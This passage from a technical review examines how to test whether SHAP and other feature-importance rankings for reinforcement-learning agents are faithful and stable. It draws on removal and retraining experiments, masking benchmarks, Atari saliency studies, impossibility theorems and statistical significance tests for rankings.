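3. combined the values into one importance score per feature, dividing by the spread of each action dimension as described earlier;
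4. fixed one feature at its average value, let the agent play 100 more episodes, and recorded the average return;
5. repeated step 4 for every other feature.

If the importance scores reflect what the agent needs, hiding a high-scoring feature should leave the agent with little return, so the correlation between importance and remaining return should be strongly negative.

| Task | Features | Return with all features | Correlation |
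|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 354 | −0.909 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 279 | −0.829 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,470 | −0.687 |
| Ant | 27 | 5,967 | −0.557 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 12,098 | −0.530 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3,660 | −0.036 |

SHAP importance accounts for 83% of the variation in remaining return in Swimmer but 28% in HalfCheetah. For many pairs of features in HalfCheetah, hiding the lower-scoring one lowers return more. Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that SHAP is valuable but that people should interpret its importance scores with caution.

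Each correlation is calculated from only a few data points, one per feature. By a standard approximation, a correlation of −0.909 across eight features has a 95% interval from about −0.57 to −0.98, and HalfCheetah's interval runs from −0.07 to −0.81. The correlations also measure how closely the points fit a straight line, which isn't quite the same as whether the two rankings agree. Engelhardt and colleagues list only one trained agent per task. The 100 episodes show how consistently that agent plays, but not whether another agent trained the same way would produce a similar correlation.

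Hopper, a one-legged robot, is the exception. Hiding any one of its 11 features cut the return to almost the same low level, so no ranking could have predicted the small differences well. The near-zero correlation in this task is therefore weak evidence against SHAP.

An average return can also be unlike the return of any typical episode. When the Swimmer agent could not observe the angle of its front tip, its episodes went either very well or very badly, with few in between, so the average fell between two clusters. To swim, the robot has to swing its rear joint to the opposite side from the tip. Without the angle, the agent still observes the tip's angular velocity, but this is zero at both ends of the swing, so the agent has to guess which end the tip is at. It earns a good return if it guesses right, but the robot comes to a standstill if it guesses wrong.

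Hiding features one at a time also misses how they work together. Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding several features at once often broke the agent completely, even when hiding each one alone had done little harm. Redundancy would explain this, because an agent that can rely on either of two features fails only when both are hidden. The Shapley value splits the credit between such features, and the one-at-a-time test would wrongly give it a lower score for doing so. An engineer who wants to drop the bottom half of a ranking to save on sensors would therefore need to test hiding that whole set together.

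The ranking and the test also cover different things, because the SHAP scores explain behaviour and the test measures outcomes. Engelhardt and colleagues knew this and wanted to find out how well the scores predict the outcomes. But a weak correlation doesn't by itself show that the scores are unfaithful to the policy's behaviour.

### What lost return measures

A more general problem with removal tests is that the blinded agent ends up in situations it never trained on.

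First, the altered input may be impossible, as with marginal filling-in. For example, a joint's angle can't stay fixed while the joint is turning. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting inputs unlike those an agent normally meets, creates such inputs to test the detectors. One of its methods sets features to zero at random, which it describes as producing a strongly out-of-distribution state. Another shuffles a feature's values over time, so that each value is plausible but no longer fits the other features. Removal tests and permutation importance use much the same operations to "remove" a feature.

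Second, the blinded agent's mistakes can compound, like those of a learner that copies an expert. The SHAP scores average over $d_\pi$, the distribution of states that the original agent visits. The blinded agent follows $\pi_{\setminus j}$, the policy with feature $j$ fixed, and earns its return in the states it visits itself, which have distribution $d_{\pi_{\setminus j}}$. The two distributions may overlap little after the first few steps.

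The lost return therefore depends on both how much the policy relies on the feature and how much mistakes reduce the return in that task. Suppose a robot earns 3 points per step for 1,000 steps. Without feature A, it moves clumsily all the time but stays upright, and earns 2 points per step, or 2,000 in total. Without feature B, it moves normally until it mistimes a landing at step 100 and falls, which ends the episode with 300 points. Lost return ranks B as much more important than A, even though removing A changes the robot's actions more on average.

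Something similar seems to have happened in the robot tasks. Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of the cases in which hiding a low-scoring feature sharply reduced the return. In every one, the robot fell over or reached a state that the simulator classes as "unhealthy", which ends the episode. They speculate that these cases are more likely in tasks where a robot can suddenly and irreversibly fail, such as Hopper, than in Swimmer, where it can't fall. Walker2d doesn't fully fit this pattern, because its robot can also fall but its correlation was stronger than that of HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early.

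An operator wants to know if losing one sensor makes a robot fall, regardless of that sensor's average effect on the action. But the fall doesn't measure how heavily the policy weights the sensor.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if the model was trained on the kind of altered inputs those interventions create. The paper is about language models, but an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent fails the second condition when an intervention hides a feature, because the agent saw every feature throughout training.

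### Retraining without the feature

The usual response is to train a new agent without the feature, so that it learns to act on the reduced input and is familiar with it. Engelhardt and colleagues did this for Hopper, setting one feature to zero throughout training and evaluation. For eight of the 11 features, the new agents reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 with all features visible. The exceptions were the torso angle, the thigh angle and the foot's angular velocity.

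So the blinded Hopper agent collapsed mostly because its particular policy depended on features that the task doesn't require. An agent can still learn the task when most of the features are removed one at a time. The importance scores predicted returns after retraining no better than they predicted returns after blinding. Their correlation with the retrained returns was 0.205, which has the wrong sign and is too weak to mean much.

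This isn't evidence against the scores either, because a retrained agent is a different policy. It may have learned to infer the missing information from other features, or found a gait that doesn't need it. A lander retrained without its leg-contact flags could presumably infer contact from its height and speed, even if the original lander relied on the flags to cut its engines. Retraining shows which features the task requires but not which ones the original policy uses, so Engelhardt and colleagues say not to expect the original agent's importance scores to match the retrained agents' returns.

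Retraining can also fail if the removal leaves useful information behind. Researchers who study image classifiers use a version of the test called ROAR, which removes the highest-scoring parts of each training image and trains a new classifier on what remains. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) reports that leftover information distorts the result when parts are removed in order of signed score, starting with the highest. Parts with large negative scores stay in the image, and the new network can learn from them. Occluding every influential part, whatever its sign, made the objects unrecognisable. The same problem arises for an agent if features are removed by signed score instead of by absolute size.

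### Comparing outputs on logged states

Another way to avoid compounding mistakes is to test the policy without running the environment. One can alter some features of states the agent has already visited and see whether the policy's output changes. The altered inputs may still be impossible, but a bad action no longer affects later states.

Xiong and colleagues did this in XRL-Bench for seven explanation methods and four tasks with lists of features as input: Lunar Lander, Cart Pole, Flappy Bird and a commercial basketball game with 520 features. Two of their measures replace features with zero and count how often the agent still makes the same choice:

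- AIM masks the $K$ most important features. A low value is good, because the choice should change.
- AUM masks the $K$ least important ones. A high value is good.

The other two measures, PGI and PGU, add a little random noise to some of the features and record the average change in the output, $\mathbb{E}\,|f(x)-f(x')|$. PGI adds noise to the features ranked most important and should be high, while PGU adds it to those ranked least important and should be low. Xiong and colleagues summarize the results over all values of $K$ by taking the area under the curve.

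Their own method, TabularSHAP, won seven of the eight masking comparisons but only one of the eight noise comparisons. TabularLIME, which explains each decision by fitting a simple model to nearby inputs, won four of the noise comparisons, and methods based on gradients won the other three. In Lunar Lander the order of these three methods reverses completely:

| Method | AIM (low is good) | AUM (high is good) | PGI (high is good) | PGU (low is good) |
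|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.258 | 4.895 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.930 | 4.375 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 |

The Cart Pole results are even odder because the two tests conflict. TabularSHAP had the best masking scores there (0.134 and 0.960), but noise on the features it ranked highest changed the output less than noise on those it ranked lowest (0.452 against 0.522), the opposite of what a good ranking should produce.

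Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the noise measures, which they say lack a solid theoretical basis. That may understate the problems with masking. A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of test measure different properties of the policy. Suppose a lander's throttle command is $5v$, where $v$ is velocity, plus 1 if the height is above 0.5, and the lander is at height 1.0 with $v = 0.01$. Setting height to zero changes the command by 1, while setting velocity to zero changes it by only 0.05. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never takes the height below 0.5, so adding it to height has practically no effect, while adding it to velocity changes the command by about 0.4 on average. Masking therefore ranks height first and noise ranks velocity first, and both describe the policy correctly.

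Masking with zero can hide a feature's importance. If a feature is already close to zero, masking it barely changes the input, so the feature looks unimportant however strongly the policy responds to it. In Lunar Lander, zero is also not a neutral substitute for a missing reading, because zeros for position, speed and tilt describe a craft sitting upright and motionless on the pad.

In Flappy Bird, the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, so its choice often stays the same when the input changes. Masking the top-ranked features should change the choice more often than masking the bottom-ranked ones, but it did so only for TabularSHAP. For the other six methods, it changed the choice less often.

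The benchmark's comparisons are less firm than scores given to two or three decimal places suggest. Each task has only one trained agent. Some methods give negative scores, so Xiong and colleagues ranked features by both absolute size and signed value and reported whichever ranking did better. TabularSHAP computes its scores for a set of decision trees that imitate the agent, so its good masking results show that features important to the trees tend to matter to the network too, but not that the network combines them in the same way.

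Disagreement between tests isn't peculiar to agents. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three well-known criteria can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Two of the criteria closely resemble the masking measures. If $s(x)$ is the probability the model gives to its choice, and an explanation selects a set of features $R$, then

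$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}),$$

where $x^R$ keeps only the selected features and $x^{\setminus R}$ removes them. Sufficiency should be low and comprehensiveness high.

A variant of the self-driving car example shows how they can conflict. The car turns right with probability 0.5 if it sees nothing. Seeing the arrow, the distance or both adds 0.4, and seeing a lane marking adds 0.1.

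| Selected feature | Probability with only this feature | Sufficiency | Probability without this feature | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Lane marking | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The arrow scores higher as an explanation on sufficiency, but the lane marking scores higher on comprehensiveness. This is because the policy can use the distance when the arrow is missing, but has no substitute for the lane marking.

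Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" leaves several choices open, such as which altered inputs to compare and what counts as a good response, and that the intended use has to determine them. That seems right for agents too, because a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a stated purpose. For example, someone worried about a broken sensor should replace the feature with whatever a broken sensor would output and measure return, while someone worried about slightly inaccurate sensors should add realistic noise.

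### Atari agents and their importance maps

The first tests of faithfulness for agents, from 2019 to 2021, used neural networks that play Atari games from the screen image. They tested saliency maps, which colour the parts of the screen that influence the network most. These maps deal with pixels, but the difficulties the studies found also apply to rankings of named features.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers were using saliency maps by collecting 46 claims about agents from 11 papers. Forty of the claims used a map to explain the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment. Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations in versions of the games whose internal state they could edit, so that the altered screens still showed valid game states.

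In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap in the wall lets the ball through to hit bricks from behind. The saliency map was bright around such a gap, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the bright area should move with the wall when the wall is shifted sideways. Instead, the gap became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Mirroring the scene didn't preserve the pattern either.

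In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, but the score's salience hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in salience ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. In a third test, also in Amidar, the researchers checked whether nearby enemies were more salient than distant ones, as they had appeared to be. When they moved the enemies, distance had almost no effect on salience.

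Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. The Breakout result counts against the explanation that the agent aims at gaps. The map itself may still have been accurate, since a network could well respond to a gap on the right of the screen and ignore one on the left. In Amidar, the map was arguably right about the score's importance, because tampering with the score hurt the agent's performance. However, the map couldn't show how the agent used the score. A ranking of named features has the same limit. If tilt ranks first, we still don't know whether the lander corrects its tilt or exploits it.

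Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, used a test that doesn't require interpreting the gameplay. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, one layer after another, starting from the output. A saliency map that depends on what the network learned should change a lot. They tested five methods on agents for four games, with 1,000 states per game.

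Most methods passed, but the one that Greydanus and colleagues designed for Atari agents depended little on the output layer, which turns everything before it into a decision. Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the method's formula, which adds up the changes in the outputs for all actions. When they measured only the change for the action the agent chose, the method depended much more on the output layer. They point out that this kind of check can only identify methods that don't work at all, so a method can pass it and still rank the inputs badly.

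To compare how well five methods rank pixels, Huber and colleagues started with a fully obscured screen and gradually uncovered it, most salient pixels first. The faster the network's output recovered, the better the ranking. The best-scoring method depended on how they obscured the screen. For the Pac-Man agent's estimate of how good its situation was, a method that covers patches of the screen in black scored 3.08 when the obscured pixels were black, compared with 0.53 for a random ordering. When the obscured pixels were random noise, the same method scored 0.54, worse than the random ordering's 0.85. Changing the patches from black to grey raised the method's score with noise to 2.98 and lowered its score with black pixels to about the level of a random ordering.

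The best method also depended on whether the test measured the value of the situation or the advantage of the chosen action over the alternatives. So in these tests, a good score mainly meant that the explanation and the test measured the same quantity and represented missing inputs the same way.

### Games with a known answer

A cleaner approach is to train the agent on partial inputs, so that nobody has to invent replacement values for the hidden ones. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) does this with Connect Four, where two players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to get four in a row. During training, the researchers hid the colours of a random share of the pieces, up to half for one agent and up to all for another. The agents could still see which squares were full, so they could always make a legal move.

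Wäldchen and colleagues also collected 500 boards on which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move. The move completes a line with three pieces already on the board. Those pieces are the obvious reason for the move, so ranking them on top is close to a correct answer. Sampled Shapley values identified at least two of the three on at least 75% of the boards, as long as the calculation kept at least half of the colours visible.

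Going beyond that made the results worse, even for the agent that had trained with everything hidden. When more than half of the colours were missing, its choices were essentially random on many boards. There is no clearly best move to learn from so little information, and the training didn't push the agent strongly enough towards giving the moves equal probabilities. Training on partial inputs is therefore not enough if the training goal doesn't make sense for those inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest using agents that learn to estimate values instead, since "about a 50% chance of winning" is a sensible estimate even for a nearly blank board.

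Several quick methods that lack the Shapley value's guarantees, including plain gradients, were much better than sampled Shapley values at finding the three pieces. One was guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when researchers randomised an image classifier's weights. The two results may differ because the randomisation check doesn't carry over from image classifiers to a small game network. Another possibility is that the Connect Four test is too easy, since the known answer comes from the rules of the game and a method that tends to highlight lines of pieces could find it without reflecting much of what the network learned. Wäldchen and colleagues also found that another method, which searches for a small set of pieces that preserves the decision, often selected pieces that led to the right move for a different reason. The network may sometimes use those pieces too.

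They then compared every pair of methods over 1,000 games, in which each side's agent saw only the half of the colours selected by its method. Guided backpropagation, the search method and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation for neural networks) did best. This is a removal test scored by wins, but it doesn't give the agent unfamiliar inputs.

Training with hidden colours produces a weaker agent. Against a search program that simulated 1,000 games, an agent trained on full boards won 94% of the time, one trained with up to half the colours hidden won 66%, and one trained with up to all of them hidden won 47%. Like retraining, the method explains an agent built for the purpose, so it can't fix an unreliable ranking for an agent already trained in the ordinary way.

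*EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) trains a single network to handle masked features and uses it both to choose actions and to compute the Shapley values that explain them. In tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper, which are small enough to compute exact Shapley values, the method gave more accurate explanations of the expected return and its uncertainty. Agreement with the exact values shows that the approximation is good, but not that Shapley values are the right thing to compute. There is a theorem relevant to that second question.

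### What a single score can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how a model's output would respond to a change in one feature near the current input. For example, would a little more tilt increase the side-booster command, decrease it or leave it alone? The theorem covers methods with two properties:

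- Completeness: this is Shapley's efficiency axiom, so the scores add up to the output minus its background average.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP have both properties. Conditional SHAP lacks the second when features are correlated, as in the example with the unused horizontal velocity, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

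Suppose the user has two hypotheses about the model's response and decides between them by looking at the score. Let specificity be the worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. If the class of models is rich enough, which holds for neural networks of reasonable size, then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

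A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the score beats guessing in the worst case. The proof constructs a model for any combination of score and behaviour near the current input.

For example, suppose the only feature is tilt, which ranges from −1 to 1. The background data is spread evenly over that range, and the current tilt is 0. Completeness then fixes the score as $f(0) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.

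- Network A outputs 0 for any tilt within 0.2 of zero. Beyond that, the output rises by 5 per unit of tilt in either direction. Its average output is 1.6, so tilt scores −1.6, although a small tilt has no effect.
- Network B outputs the tilt itself. Its average output is 0, so tilt scores 0, although any change in tilt changes the output.

The score depends on what the network does far from the current state, but the user is asking about its behavior nearby. A plain gradient gives the correct answer in both cases, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it does so in general for small enough changes.

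A worst-case theorem doesn't show how well the scores work on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on both tasks. Gradients and other local methods could do better on tabular data, but no method did better on images. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time even for a very simple family of one-feature models, $ax^n - x$ with random $a$.

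The theorem weakens the case for an importance ranking less than for a single score, because it concerns one input at a time and a ranking averages absolute scores over many states. For network B, the average absolute score over the whole range of tilts is 0.5, which correctly shows that tilt matters. The correlations that Engelhardt and colleagues found in Swimmer and LunarLander also suggest that averaged scores carry some information. But the theorem does rule out a common use of SHAP, which is to see a score near zero for one puzzling decision and conclude that the agent would have done the same whatever that feature's value.

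### Asking the policy directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a cruder alternative, which is to state exactly what one wants to know, then run the model many times on altered inputs and observe the outputs. To find out whether the throttle responds to height in a certain state, one would change the height and read the throttle.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built this into a system that explains agents in plain language. They trained three agents for Crafter, an open-world survival game, with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model answers questions about an agent's decisions using SHAP and other tools. Before answering, it splits its draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the game state and running the agent. For example, to test the claim that the agent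 made a pickaxe to gather iron, the system can remove the iron and check whether the agent still makes one.

To score an explanation, the same language model derives five predictions from it, each pairing an edit to the state with the action that should follow. The score is the share of predictions that come true when the real agent runs on the edited state. Over 41 scenarios, the system scored 0.46 with the testing step and 0.17 without it. Asking the model to reflect on its draft without testing anything gave 0.18, and a language model with no tools scored 0.14. The untested explanations were just as fluent and relevant by the researchers' other measures, so a reader could not easily have told that they were mostly wrong.

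The small gap between 0.14 and 0.17 suggests that SHAP scores and the other tools did little on their own to help a language model predict these agents. This isn't a clean test of SHAP, though, since a weak explanation could come from bad scores or from a language model that misread good ones. Kim and colleagues also note that they studied only one game and that each explanation is tested on its own set of predictions, so some tests may be easier than others. The system checks its claims with the same kind of state edits that the benchmark uses to score them, which presumably helps its score. An edited state can also be as unfamiliar to the agent as a state with a hidden feature. The agent's response shows what the policy does in that state, but it may reveal little about what the policy does in situations the agent actually meets.

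## Measuring stability and separating it from estimation error

Testing whether a ranking is stable is easier than testing whether it is faithful, because it doesn't require knowing the correct ranking. The test compares two rankings produced with only the condition of interest changed. It requires a measure of how well two rankings agree and an estimate of how much they would disagree if nothing about the agent had changed.

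### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If feature $i$ has rank $r_i$ in one ranking and $s_i$ in the other, and there are $n$ features and no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - s_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of feature pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that the two rankings have in common.

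*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) introduced several agreement measures after interviews with data scientists about what they regard as disagreement. One is rank agreement, which *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines as the share of the top $k$ features that have the same rank in both lists. Another, sign agreement, compares the signs of scores, so it works for single decisions but not for averages of absolute scores.

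Suppose three rankings of Cart Pole's four features come out as follows.

| Feature | Ranking A | Ranking B | Ranking C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cart velocity | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Pole angle | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pole angular velocity | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A and B differ by one place on two features, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. The other values follow in the same way.

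| Pair | Spearman | Kendall | Top-2 overlap | Top-2 rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | −0.8 | −0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B and C | −0.4 | −0.33 | 0.5 | 0 |

Rank agreement puts A closer to C than to B because A and C both rank cart velocity second. By Spearman's correlation, however, A and C are near opposites. An engineer who can afford two backup sensors would probably want to measure overlap, since the order of the two doesn't matter. It's safer to choose the measure before seeing the results because the choice can change the answer so much.

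All of these measures ignore the sizes of the scores. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022), a study of text classifiers, objects that Kendall's $\tau$ harshly penalises tiny differences between features of nearly equal importance, and recommends Pearson's correlation between the scores themselves. For example, if one run gives four features scores of 0.50, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.50, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11, the Spearman correlation is only 0.2 and Kendall's $\tau$ is 0, but Pearson's correlation is 0.997. However, one dominant feature can push Pearson's correlation close to 1 even when the other scores change, so it would be a poor guide for deciding which of the three minor features to drop. Reporting both kinds of measure seems best.

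### How much agreement chance produces

Four features can be ranked in 24 orders. For any given ranking, one order matches it exactly and three differ from it only by a swap of two neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Two unrelated rankings of four features therefore have a one in six chance (4 out of 24) of a correlation of 0.8 or more, and a one in 24 chance of agreeing perfectly.

Chance agreement between rankings becomes less of a problem as the number of features grows. For unrelated rankings, the standard deviation of Spearman's correlation is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.58 for Cart Pole's four features, 0.38 for LunarLander's eight and 0.20 for Ant's 27. With eight features, a correlation of 0.8 or more arises by chance about 1% of the time. Top-$k$ overlap should also be compared with its chance average, which is $k/n$. In the Cart Pole example, the overlap of 0.5 between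 A and C equals this average. With eight features, two random top-three lists share at least two features 29% of the time.

A permutation baseline handles all these cases. It shuffles the ranks many times, recalculates the measure each time, and counts how often the shuffled rankings agree at least as well as the real ones. With several rankings, it's best to shuffle each separately and recalculate the average over all pairs, because the pairs aren't independent. If B is close to A and C is nearly the reverse of A, then C can't be close to B. For the same reason, the average correlation among $m$ rankings can't fall below $-1/(m-1)$. For three rankings the minimum is −0.5, so the average of −0.13 in the example should be compared with −0.5 rather than −1.

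Beating the permutation baseline is still only weak evidence of stability. Suppose two landers both rank the leg-contact flags seventh and eighth, since the flags are zero for most of any flight, and order the other six features in unrelated ways. Such pairs of rankings have an average correlation of 0.58, and many would pass a permutation test at the 5% level. The rankings would be similar, but only in where they place two features that nobody was unsure about.

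### The noise floor

The noise floor is the disagreement between rankings from repeated runs of the same method on the same agent and states. Because KernelSHAP samples at random, its rankings can change even when the agent doesn't. If two agents' rankings have a correlation of 0.85, and rankings from repeated runs on each agent also have an average correlation of 0.85, the comparison is not evidence that the agents differ.

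When the reruns agree better than the agents do, a standard correction from psychological testing gives a rough idea of the real difference:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} \approx \frac{\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{\rho_{AA}\,\rho_{BB}}} .$$

Here $\rho_{AB}$ is the correlation between the two agents' rankings, and $\rho_{AA}$ and $\rho_{BB}$ are the average correlations between reruns on each agent. With values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.71. The formula assumes independent errors, and it's only approximate for ranks because it was designed for scores.

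A single average hides where in the ranking the noise lies. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, look for the part of a ranking that one can trust. They ran each explanation method 50 times on each input and estimated the distribution of every feature's score. For two features with score densities $p$ and $q$, they define the distance

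$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)},$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if the top $k$ features are all separated from each other by at least a chosen distance, and $k$ is the largest number for which this holds. If both scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a gap of one standard deviation between their averages gives a distance of 0.55, and a gap of two gives 0.81.

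Conti and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers on four datasets, with 50 inputs from each. On two of them, SHAP had practically no noise floor because it used enough samples to return identical scores on every run. On the other two, some of its scores overlapped. Across the methods, features near the bottom of the ranking were generally harder to separate than those near the top. The DiCE method did little better than random scores on one dataset. In a separate simulation, putting more features into the same range of importance reduced $k$ because the gaps between neighbours got smaller. Ant's 27 features should therefore be harder to order reliably than LunarLander's eight.

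### How background data affects the error

Engelhardt and colleagues directly measured one source of noise in SHAP values for reinforcement-learning agents, the choice of background states. They collected states from ten episodes, about 1,700 for LunarLander and 10,000 for each robot, and reduced them to a background set of 1 to 1,000 states, either by random sampling or by k-means clustering, which groups similar states and keeps the centre of each group. They then computed SHAP values for a fixed set of 1,000 states from other episodes and repeated every run five times. They defined error as the root-mean-square difference from the values obtained with 1,000 background states, in units of each action's standard deviation.

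In every task, the error followed a power law, $\text{error} \approx c\,N_b^{-\beta}$, where $N_b$ is the number of background states. The values in the last two columns below were calculated from the fitted formulas with $N_b = 100$.

| Task | $\beta$, sampling | $\beta$, clustering | Error at 100, sampling | Error at 100, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
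| Swimmer | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Hopper | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Walker2d | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Ant | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.030 | 0.017 |

Under random sampling, $\beta$ is close to 0.5, the normal rate for an average of independent draws. The error therefore falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N_b}$, and halving it takes four times as many states. Clustering gives a smaller error because the centres represent the whole collection more evenly than a random sample does. In Ant, the error falls no faster with clustering, but it is a little over half as large as with random sampling. Clustering takes at most minutes, while the SHAP calculation can take hours.

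Engelhardt and colleagues found that five background states were enough to bring the error well below the spread of the SHAP values, and they call KernelSHAP remarkably robust. That may be enough for approximate scores, but a ranking can need more precision. With five randomly sampled states, the fitted error in LunarLander is about 0.23, while that agent's importance scores lie between 0 and roughly 0.5. Averaging over many explained states removes some of this error, but not all of it, because they all use the same background set. If the background states have too high an average tilt, tilt's score is off in every explained state. The experiment also didn't record how often features changed places, so it doesn't show how much estimation error alone changes the rankings. Anyone with the agent could measure this by ranking the features in each of the five repeats.

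### Testing whether one feature outranks another

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) offers a test that doesn't need dozens of reruns. Shapley values estimated by sampling are averages of many random contributions, so the spread of those contributions gives their uncertainty. The test estimates how likely the observed order is to be due to sampling luck. It also accounts for the top feature's estimate being more likely to be too high, since the feature was ranked first because of that estimate.

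In the usual case, where the runner-up is the closest rival, the test confirms the top feature if

$$\frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2/n_1 + \sigma_2^2/n_2}} > z_{1-\alpha/2} ,$$

where $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the estimated scores, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of single contributions, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of samples. For an error rate $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold is 1.96. If it passes, the test moves on to second place, then third, and stops at the first failure. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, all the places it has confirmed are correct. A variant tests whether the top $K$ features are the right set, ignoring their order.

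Rearranging the formula gives the number of samples each feature needs:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}\right)^2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2).$$

Distinguishing scores of 0.30 and 0.25, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, takes about 770 samples. If the scores are 0.300 and 0.275, it takes about 3,070. Near-ties therefore take many samples to resolve and are often not worth resolving.

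Goldwasser and Hooker tried the test on neural networks for five datasets, explaining 30 inputs per dataset 50 times each. The share of runs with a wrongly confirmed rank stayed within the chosen error rate in every setting. On a credit dataset with 20 features, the test typically confirmed only the top one or two places. At the 5% level, it failed to confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. Many published top-five lists are presumably no more reliable.

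Adding samples after a failed test until it passes raises the error rate, because each new check is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker provide two algorithms that avoid this problem. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that stays valid however often one checks it. StableSHAP discards the old samples for an unresolved pair of features and draws a new, larger batch, so most of its sampling goes to pairs near the top of the ranking that are close in importance.

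Applying such tests to an agent's overall ranking also requires accounting for correlation between successive states. Goldwasser and Hooker's framework covers averages of absolute SHAP values over many inputs, but it treats the inputs as independent draws. Under a common approximation, $N$ states whose successive scores have a correlation of $r$ carry about as much information as $N(1-r)/(1+r)$ independent states. If $r = 0.95$, the 1,700 logged states from LunarLander would be equivalent to about 44 independent ones, and a test that treated all 1,700 as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty. Resampling whole episodes instead of single states would avoid this problem, though ten episodes are few for the purpose.

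### Errors that reruns don't reveal

A method with a small noise floor gives similar rankings on every rerun, but those rankings can all contain the same error. The absolute value in the importance formula causes one such error. Suppose feature A has a true score of 0.03 in every state, estimated almost without noise, and feature B has a true score of zero, with estimates that vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. B's estimates are as likely to be negative as positive, but taking absolute values makes them all positive, so B's average over states is about 0.04 and B ranks above A. With thousands of states, this happens on almost every rerun. Using more coalitions per state exposes the error because it shrinks B's score but not A's.

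Noise can also produce a ranking when no feature affects the agent's action. One of the three Ms. Pac-Man agents that Qian and colleagues trained never varied its action, so its SHAP values were all negligible. Sorting them would still produce a complete ranking.

In small games, researchers can compare estimated Shapley values with exact ones. Farhadyar and colleagues did this for explanations of expected return in tic-tac-toe against a random opponent. For their method and two alternatives, the average Spearman correlation with the exact values was between 0.63 and 0.67. This average varied by only about 0.01 across three seeds, even though the rankings were well short of correct. The errors come partly from the networks that learned to estimate the return, not just from sampling noise.

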